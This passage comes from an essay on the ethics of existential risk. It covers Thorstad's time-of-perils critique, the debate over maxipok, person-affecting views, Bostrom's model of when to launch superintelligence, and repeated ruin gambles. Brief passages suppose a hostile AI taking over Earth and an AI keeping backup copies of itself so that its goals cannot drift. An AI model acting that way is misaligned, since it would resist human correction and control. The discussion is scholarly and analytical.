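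Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, or five years, whereas Bostrom estimated that a reduction of one percentage point is worth over ten million years. Both calculations are total utilitarian and neutral about risk. They differ because Bostrom's is based on an expected future of a billion years, which requires the risk of extinction to be about one in ten million per century.

This creates a difficulty for people who think existential risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. A high risk this century makes it easier to believe that a safeguard could remove several percentage points of it. But if later centuries are just as dangerous, humanity probably won't last long enough for the safeguard to do much good. Thorstad's example is an action that cuts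 this century's risk by a trillionth, which in his model is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With eight billion people alive, that is less than one year of one person's life. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Bostrom expects later centuries to be worth far more than this one, so assuming constant value may seem unfair to him. Thorstad therefore lets value grow. If a century's value rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5v. If it rises with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5v, and with the cube, 60.5v. One might expect cubic growth if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. These gains are larger than under constant value, but far smaller than those in "Astronomical Waste". At a 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 1 in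 5 billion, and spreading across the Virgo Supercluster would take hundreds of thousands of centuries even near the speed of light. If the risk is 0.2% per century, however, cubic growth raises the value of a 10% cut to about 75 million v.

Making a small reduction in risk permanent doesn't help much either. If every century has the same value v and carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, lowering the risk to 18% in every future century gains about 0.56v, while lowering it to 2% gains 45v.

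### Whether humanity is in a time of perils

V can be enormous even when the risk is high today, if the risk will soon fall. Thorstad calls the view that it will the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, and cutting its risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains 0.02 × 10,000v, or 200v. The same cut gained 0.1v when the risk stayed at 20% in every century.

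More generally, let the high risk r last for n centuries, including this one, and let q be the risk per century after that. The gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] + fr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The rest is the gain from the safer period, and it shrinks quickly as n grows, because people who survive this century must also survive the other dangerous ones to reach it. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth when r is 20%. The figures are Thorstad's, except those in the one-century column, which follow from his formula.

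| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so spending heavily to survive the weekend makes sense. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to make their remaining days as happy as possible.

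The usual explanation for high risk today is that new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so this explanation alone suggests that the risk will rise. Someone who expects a short period of danger followed by very low risk needs a reason to think that people will get much better at managing risk.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains how these virtues would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A country with 5% of the world's population, for example, might neglect dangers to the other 95%, while a united world would not. But unity would make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to whoever was deciding. Even if the risk fell by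 the same factor, from 20% to 1%, a 10% cut this century would be worth at most 2v, as the table shows.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so the optimal allocation shifts more workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar path, rising as a country develops and falling once it is rich.

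Thorstad's main doubt is that the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a technology that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also send one toward it. And real societies don't allocate resources optimally. Every country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety, and the people with the most to gain haven't been born.

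Settling other planets is another proposed way to end the dangerous period. It would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates all natural existential risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk of all kinds. Thorstad doubts that a Martian colony would survive a hostile artificial intelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but people won't establish them for millennia. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage every risk.

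These objections show that the time of perils hypothesis hasn't been established, but a total utilitarian doesn't need it to be. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the risk falling to 0.01% after this century, and a 95% chance to it staying at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 10v in expectation, compared with about 200v if the hypothesis were certain and 0.1v if it were false. The expected value falls back near 0.1v only if one is almost sure that the risk will stay high.

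A weakness of this reply is that it makes the answer depend on the most optimistic possibilities. A 1% chance that later risk is as low as one in ten million would add about 2,000v, and nobody has good evidence about whether that chance is 1% or a thousandth of that. Thorstad's model can therefore still support a lot of spending on survival, and he accepts that some safeguards may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. But the model shows that a safeguard's value depends on a guess about risk in the distant future.

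### Futures between ruin and success

Maxipok divides outcomes into existential catastrophes and OK outcomes, and treats all OK outcomes alike. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this is a mistake even for people who care above all about the very long-term future.

In one of their examples, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would lower this risk of extinction from 1% to zero. But it would also increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Maxipok implies accepting the world government. Yet if a future without it is worth K, the expected value is 0.99K if we reject it and 0.95K if we accept it.

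MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes these to P* and K*, it gains

(P* − P)K + P*(K* − K).

The first part comes from making survival more likely, and the second from making the future better if humanity survives. For the world government, these parts are 0.01K and −0.05K. The 5% loss is neither a setback, because it is permanent, nor ruin, because 95% of the future's value remains. A total utilitarian should consider it about as bad as a five-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction.

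Maxipok would still be a good guide if such cases were very rare. They would be if, whatever anyone does, the future were almost certain to be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

The first, which Bostrom has suggested, is that any sufficiently good civilization will tend over time toward the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them.

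Another argument is that the future can only be so good, and that most futures in which humanity survives will come close to that limit. But the limit would have to be low enough for most of these futures to approach it and high enough for the present world to fall far short of it. In any case, a total utilitarian can't use this defense, because total utilitarianism adds up welfare without any such limit.

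The third argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly all other likely uses, so any future that missed it would be worth comparatively little. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. If groups that put their resources to the best use controlled 30% of space, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and changing that share by even one percentage point would matter a great deal.

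For such changes to matter as much as survival, their effects must last as long as humanity does. MacAskill and Assadi think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. Artificial intelligence could make them permanent, for example, by enforcing a constitution and keeping backup copies of itself to prevent its goals from drifting. A dictator who initially held power for only ten years might use that time to stay in power until such a system existed. MacAskill and Assadi's estimate is a judgment that would be hard to test.

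Their argument is awkward for anyone who relies on the time of perils, because keeping extinction risk at one in ten million per century might well require very long-lasting institutions. In that case, the event that makes V enormous also settles much of how good the future will be, and a total utilitarian has to consider both effects.

One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary that MacAskill and Assadi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Bostrom himself calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. A few counterexamples don't refute a rule of thumb. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. The same reader defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent arrangements that keep humanity from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value of those futures. If so, these arrangements are existential catastrophes,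 and following maxipok already means trying to prevent them.

Another reader questioned the argument about dividing up space. If a vast number of groups each controlled a small part, their differences would average out and the total would be hard to change. Survival would then be the main concern again. A third reply was that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent.

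These replies defend maxipok as a working guide, but not as a complete account of what a total utilitarian should want. One lasting change that is neither trivial nor ruinous, as in the world government example, is enough to show that the account is incomplete. It is much less clear how often people will face such choices, or whether they will be able to predict the effects.

### Whether the field should rest on total utilitarian assumptions

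The objections so far rest on the assumption that everyone's welfare counts equally and adds up. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that research on existential risk relies too heavily on that assumption. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: total utilitarianism, the view that enhanced or artificial successors could live more valuable lives than humans do, and the view that effects on the far future should decide many present choices.

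They argue that few people hold this combination of beliefs. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. The combination also has implications that many people would reject. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes not only extinction in a nuclear war but also a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. On his estimates, the Virgo Supercluster could hold ten trillion times as many people as an Earth with a population of ten billion.

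Cremer and Kemp worry about relying on an unpopular moral view when nobody knows which moral view is right and the consequences fall on everyone. They don't claim that such a view must be false. Someone who treats technological stagnation as ruin may accept large dangers to develop new technology, while someone who thinks only existential catastrophes matter much may neglect disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. Cremer and Kemp also object that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers and wealthy donors has a growing influence on which risks governments take seriously.

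Defenders can reply that the conclusion doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. MacAskill and Assadi maintain that many moral views, including some non-utilitarian and some risk-averse ones, give overriding importance to the long-term future. Bostrom makes a similar point when he allows for values beyond welfare.

Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different moral views have reasons to prevent extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher they cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it would cause, not because people who would otherwise have been born would never exist. But such reasons don't by themselves support the claim that nearly all value lies in the far future, and Cremer and Kemp consider the non-utilitarian case for that claim weak so far. They also don't think that giving each moral theory some weight solves the problem. If each theory's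 weight is multiplied by the amount of value at stake under that theory, total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the others as soon as future populations are large.

This objection is persuasive about how much people should give up to prevent extinction. Agreeing that extinction would be terrible justifies some spending on preventing it, but trading ten million years for one percentage point depends on adding up the welfare of people who don't yet exist. The objection is weaker as a description of what the public wants. Most of the British participants surveyed by Schubert and colleagues found extinction uniquely bad once the question described a very long and good future. Many people who have never heard of total utilitarianism may therefore share part of its conclusion.

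Ord would handle moral disagreement by making humanity safe first and then taking as long as it needs to decide what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people have to decide which futures are worth protecting before they can say what counts as safe. This problem is small for extinction, which they expect most people to want to avoid, but much greater for stagnation or for a world government that watches everyone to prevent terrorism.

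They recommend that researchers study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and that a wider public help decide which risks are worth taking. Separating these questions would let people with different values use the same estimate of d. But a government choosing between a safeguard and a hospital also needs some view of V, and citizens deliberating about that choice will have to decide how much weight to give to people who can't take part.

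## What a local utilitarian would pay to avoid ruin

A local utilitarian adds up welfare as a total utilitarian does, but only within a bounded group, such as a tribe, a nation or the people now alive. The label isn't established in philosophy. It covers people who draw the boundary for quite different reasons, which affect who falls inside it.

Some people draw the boundary because they care more about their own family or country than about strangers, and they expect their government to do the same. This kind of boundary can still include future people. A nation that counts its future citizens may have thousands of years of welfare ahead of it, and it can reason about its own ruin much as a total utilitarian reasons about humanity's.

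Others leave out possible future people on principle because they hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome matters only as it affects particular people. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, sums up the idea in the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Several theorists have hoped this restriction would help them avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.

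Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, applies the idea to acts by asking whether any particular person would have a self-interested complaint against what someone did. A drowning stranger would have a complaint against a passerby who failed to help, but nobody has a complaint about never having been created.

Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes conflicting intuitions about a couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy. No existing person has to be worse off, so the decision seems to have no victim and perhaps isn't wrong at all. But the child's life could have contained the joy, knowledge and love that make other lives valuable. A blog post called *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) supports the second intuition with an extreme case in which something sterilizes everyone alive. Most people are unhappy about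 it, but life goes on until the last of them dies. The post argues that the world as a whole ultimately matters, not just the particular people in it.

A person-affecting view can count harm to people who are not yet alive. For example, it can count the harm that today's pollution will do to a child who will be born next year whatever anyone does. Counting only people now alive is simpler and stricter, and it shows most clearly how a local view affects the value of avoiding ruin.

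### What the boundary changes

Much less is at stake if only the people now alive count. If they can expect 40 more years on average, V is 40 years of welfare at the present level. A safeguard that removes a 1% chance of extinction is then worth at most 0.4 years of the group's welfare, or about five months. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" implied that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of about ten million years for the same reduction in risk.

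The boundary also removes most of the reason to treat ruin differently from other losses. For someone who counts only the welfare of the living, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of the population, leaving aside the survivors' grief and disruption. Parfit's argument for treating extinction differently does not apply, because this local utilitarian gives no weight to the future beyond the survivors' lifetimes.

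Delay is only a setback for a total utilitarian, but it is much worse for a local utilitarian, who counts only the living, because new people can't make up for the members who die while the group waits. Some safeguards, such as stores of seed, involve no delay. But if the safeguard is to postpone a technology that might save members' lives, the group has to weigh the deaths that postponing it may prevent against the deaths that will happen in the meantime.

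### Roulette and surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a case of this kind: when the people now alive should want someone to launch a superintelligence, roughly an AI far more capable than humans. Such a system might kill everyone, or might cure all diseases and reverse aging.

Bostrom compares humanity's decision about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes. Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some writers do, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

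His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

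(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97.1%.

This figure comes entirely from the ratio of 40 to 1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33.3%. Bostrom later said he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. His conclusion depends much more on whether superintelligence would cure aging than on the exact number.

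### How long to wait

A patient may also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall over time as researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Launching at time t, when the risk has fallen to p(t), gives an expected

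(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

years of life. The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years they would gain from a success, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds. This total is greatest if people wait until the risk falls to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and launch at once if the risk is already lower.

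Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. It is then best to launch when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 18.6%, because at that point the group's members would lose as much as they gain by waiting another year. A group that starts at 20% should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years.

Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and when it hardly improves, because waiting gains little. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the group should launch as soon as the risk is below about 69%. The longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and falls slowly but steadily.

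Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about what happens later. At that rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. He also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he makes utility concave, so that extra years add less to a life that is already long. Based on health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives, he makes utility proportional to the discounted total raised to the power 0.74. Doubling that total then multiplies utility by only 1.67, so a person would refuse a coin flip between doubling it and dying at once.

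The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are Bostrom's and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from his formulas and apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
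| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus concave utility | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters most when the choice is now or never. Concave utility makes the group somewhat more cautious, but not nearly enough to make the risk unacceptable. The group has no safe option, since every member will die before long anyway.

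Assuming a constant death rate shortens the waits considerably. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the early years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of eight billion people a year. At that rate, the formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 18.6%. The right threshold would be somewhat higher than 6%, because the death rate would rise as the group aged. But in the version that counts only life expectancy, a group starting at a 20% risk would still do best to wait several years, rather than eight months.

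Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Before anyone has built the system, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly, so he expects rapid progress followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

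### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom doesn't present these results as a policy. He leaves out future generations and considerations he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also points out that nobody controls the launch date, and that attempts to delay it could backfire. For example, research might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programs, and a pause meant to be brief might become permanent.

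The mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think these qualifications are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". It would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as just the result of a calculation, even though he chose which calculation to publish first. Häggström worries that policymakers and AI executives will take the result literally.

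Häggström also objects that the models count how long and how well people live but largely ignore what they want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but he expects it roughly to cancel out, since an old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. But Häggström cares about people who haven't been born, and in Bostrom's model they have no wish for an earlier launch that could offset his concern for them. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess, but if he is right, a policy based on the model would impose a trade that most people don't want. He would require at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

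Similar objections came up when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences, which may include wanting the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but said they belong in a separate analysis of existential risk. He added that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the tradeoffs. This answers the charge that the model takes the decision away from people, but not Häggström's demand for consent, because a patient can decline an operation, while nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

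Another commenter asked what would have happened if every earlier generation had reasoned this way. Each would have been willing to risk the species for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more complex view, and he thinks it's worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

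That last claim is plausible, but there are options between those two extremes. One commenter recalculated the waits for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and by Bostrom's formula the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The method is crude, as the commenter admits, because it assumes how much people will sacrifice. But it shows that the case for launching early depends on giving future people almost no weight.

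A sharper objection is to treating a chance of ruin as equivalent to certain deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the chance of catastrophe could also represent the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Under the simplest model, it would then be justified to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer that outcome to a 97% chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have descendants.

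Bostrom answered that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model would be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and ignores fairness and diminishing utility. He also suggested that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. These replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that a local utilitarian who only adds up welfare can't use.

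Some commenters doubted the list of possible outcomes. A superintelligence might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, or only the very rich might get the longer lives. If a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would barely change, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. Each of these possibilities lowers the break-even risk even if only people in the group count.

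### Growth, longer lives and acceptable risk

A group might also risk ruin to become richer. According to Bostrom's summary, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a utilitarian planner who decides how long to use a form of AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner will tolerate a much greater total risk.

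A simpler, one-time gamble shows why. Suppose a new technology will either kill everyone or make everyone 50 times richer for the rest of their lives, and that a year of life is now worth five times what a person consumes in it. If utility is logarithmic and scaled so that a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01, a year of life is worth 5 now and 5 + ln 50, or about 8.9, to someone 50 times richer. The gamble breaks even when the risk that everyone dies is 1 − 5/8.9, or 44%.

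With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption halves the value of one more dollar. If the value falls faster than that, becoming richer adds much less utility. The table shows how the break-even risk changes, first if people only become richer and then if they also live twice as long. These illustrative figures are not Jones's, and they leave out discounting and future generations.

| Value of one more dollar after consumption doubles | Richer only | Richer and living twice as long |
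|---|---|---|
| One half | 44% | 72% |
| One quarter | 16% | 58% |
| One eighth | 9% | 55% |

In the bottom two rows, even unlimited wealth wouldn't raise the break-even risk for richer lives above 17% and 9% respectively, because more consumption can add only a limited amount to the value of a year of life. Extra years avoid this limit because a person can enjoy each of them in full, so doubling life expectancy doubles what a successful gamble is worth. Concave utility for consumption therefore makes people much more cautious about gambling for growth than about gambling for longer lives.

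Someone might reply that extra years have diminishing value too. Bostrom considers an extreme version, the "full cup" view, on which a life is full after about 70 years and more years add little. Accepting it would lead to significantly later launches, since the young would have much to lose and no one would gain much from living for centuries. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people often value staying alive, but not how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

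Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety also relies on the diminishing value of consumption. Bostrom traces the idea to work by Jones and Robert Hall on health spending. Jones later argued that this diminishing value can make it optimal to slow growth or direct innovation toward saving lives.

### What present citizens would pay

A government can value safety for its present citizens without any theory about the far future. Economists commonly estimate how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

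Suppose a country of 300 million people uses this figure. A program that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by a tenth of a percentage point saves 300,000 lives in expectation, so it is worth up to $3 trillion, or $10,000 per citizen. None of this value comes from future generations or people in other countries. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue along these lines that a government applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis should spend heavily on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only its present citizens.

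This is consistent with the stake being only 40 years. At $10 million for 40 years of life, each year is worth $250,000. Removing a 1% chance of death saves an expected 0.4 years, or about five months, which is worth $100,000. That is two years of consumption for someone who consumes $50,000 a year. A safeguard that costs a year of consumption can therefore be worth buying, even though it would not be worth losing a year of life for.

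A large reduction in risk is worth less than simply scaling up the figures would suggest, because many citizens couldn't pay $100,000 and those who could would have to give up increasingly important things. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much the program would lower the risk, which is as hard for a local utilitarian to make as for anyone else. Still, it shows that preventing extinction can be a good use of public money even if only the present population counts.

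### Who gains by waiting

Guarding against an engineered pandemic costs the living some money and inconveniences them, but it need not postpone anything that would greatly lengthen their lives. A local utilitarian therefore has good reason to be cautious about pandemics. Superintelligence is different in Bostrom's model because it is both the source of the danger and the only cure for aging.

Even then, members of the same group will disagree about how long to wait. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, people with ten years left should want a launch once the risk is below about 48%, while people with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13%. Two groups with the same evidence and the same moral theory could therefore reach opposite decisions if one is much older than the other. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in bad health have less to lose and more to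 gain. He expects that if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, this will favor an earlier launch.

Medical progress could justify a longer wait for everyone. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer technology would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A few commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could be the best alternative to a dangerous launch. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. If people could become safe both individually and collectively, he wrote, it would be better to develop AI much more slowly and cautiously, even if only the living counted.

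## Repeated gambles and the advice never to stake everything

In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, humanity gambles only once. Many other dangers recur, and a risk of ruin that seems small enough to accept once may seem too large to a group that expects to accept it thousands of times. Gamblers have an old rule for repeated bets: never stake everything. Several writers have applied it to the survival of humanity.

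### How small risks add up

Suppose a group faces the same risk of ruin, p, on n separate occasions. The chance that it survives all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance of ruin each time, is 1 in 10,000, a group that runs the risk 100 times has about a 1% chance of ruin. The chance rises to 9.5% after 1,000 times, 63% after 10,000, and 99% after about 46,000.

Taleb and colleagues base an argument for extreme caution on this arithmetic. Someone who considers a one-off risk reasonable, takes it and survives will have the same reasons to take it again. If they keep taking it, they will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This argument doesn't depend on their other claim, that ruin is infinitely bad, so it might persuade someone who thinks ruin means losing a finite stake,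 V.

A government that dismisses every 1 in 10,000 risk as negligible may indeed end up running a large one. But someone who uses the break-even rule doesn't dismiss the risk, because they count an expected loss of pV against each gamble. Suppose that each gamble first brings the group a benefit b and then exposes it to the risk. Over n gambles, the group can expect to gain

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (b/p − V).

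This is positive whenever b is greater than pV, which is also the condition for accepting a single gamble. If V stays at 10,000 years and p is 1 in 10,000, each gamble has to bring more than one year's worth of welfare. If each brings two, then 10,000 gambles gain about 12,600 years' worth in expectation and lose about 6,300, despite the 63% chance of ruin. Many people would refuse such a series, but their objection would be to maximizing expected value, since adding up the risks doesn't change whether the gambles have positive expected value.

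The argument also assumes that the risk never falls. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to 2%, so the total chance of ruin stays just below 2% however long the series goes on. With independent exposures, ruin is certain in the long run only if the risks add up without limit. Risks of 1%, then half of 1%, then a third of 1%, and so on do add up without limit, but the probability of ruin doesn't reach 50% until after more than 10²⁹ exposures. Thorstad and believers in a time of perils disagree about whether humanity's risks will fall like this.

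Refusing a gamble doesn't make a group safe either, because background risk, the chance of ruin that remains whatever the group decides, accumulates over time. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, accepting a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 adds about as much danger as living through another five weeks. A group that refused every gamble for 10,000 years would still have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving that long.

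Taleb and colleagues want policymakers to avoid any action that could end in ruin, or to change the options so that none of them can. Nobody can follow this advice if every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to study a planet that hadn't survived. The record also doesn't cover dangers people have already created, such as nuclear weapons.

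Refusing a gamble that risks ruin is sometimes more dangerous than accepting it. Suppose a group faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin each year. A new technology would cut this to 1 in 10,000 but carries a 1% risk of ruin when people first use it. Over a century, the group has a 9.5% chance of ruin without the technology and a 2% chance with it. Anyone who wants the group to survive for more than about 11 years should accept the gamble.

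### Cowen's game

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then proposed a test for people who maximize expected value, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

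Bankman-Fried first wanted to confirm that the two Earths would be in separate universes. If they shared one, people from the first might have settled the second planet anyway, so the copy would be worth less than the original. Assuming separate universes, he didn't refuse to play. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, comparing the game to the St. Petersburg paradox, a lottery with infinite expected value that almost always pays out very little. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

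Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if the player keeps winning | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, all of the expected value comes from a single outcome with a probability of about 1 in 840.

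Even someone who maximizes expected value shouldn't plan to play forever. Each extra round before stopping raises the expected value, but a player who never stops will lose everything with probability 1. If only the final number of Earths counts, there is no best plan. Limiting the number of rounds ensures that there is one, but doesn't make maximizing expected value more attractive. With a limit of 100, the plan with the highest expected value is to play all 100 rounds, and the chance of surviving them is about 1 in 1.7 × 10²⁹.

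The exchange became notorious after FTX collapsed. Cowen (2024) reposted it in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* when the judge in Bankman-Fried's fraud case described him as willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. We can't tell from Bankman-Fried's crimes whether his answer to Cowen was mistaken, so we need to examine his reasoning separately.

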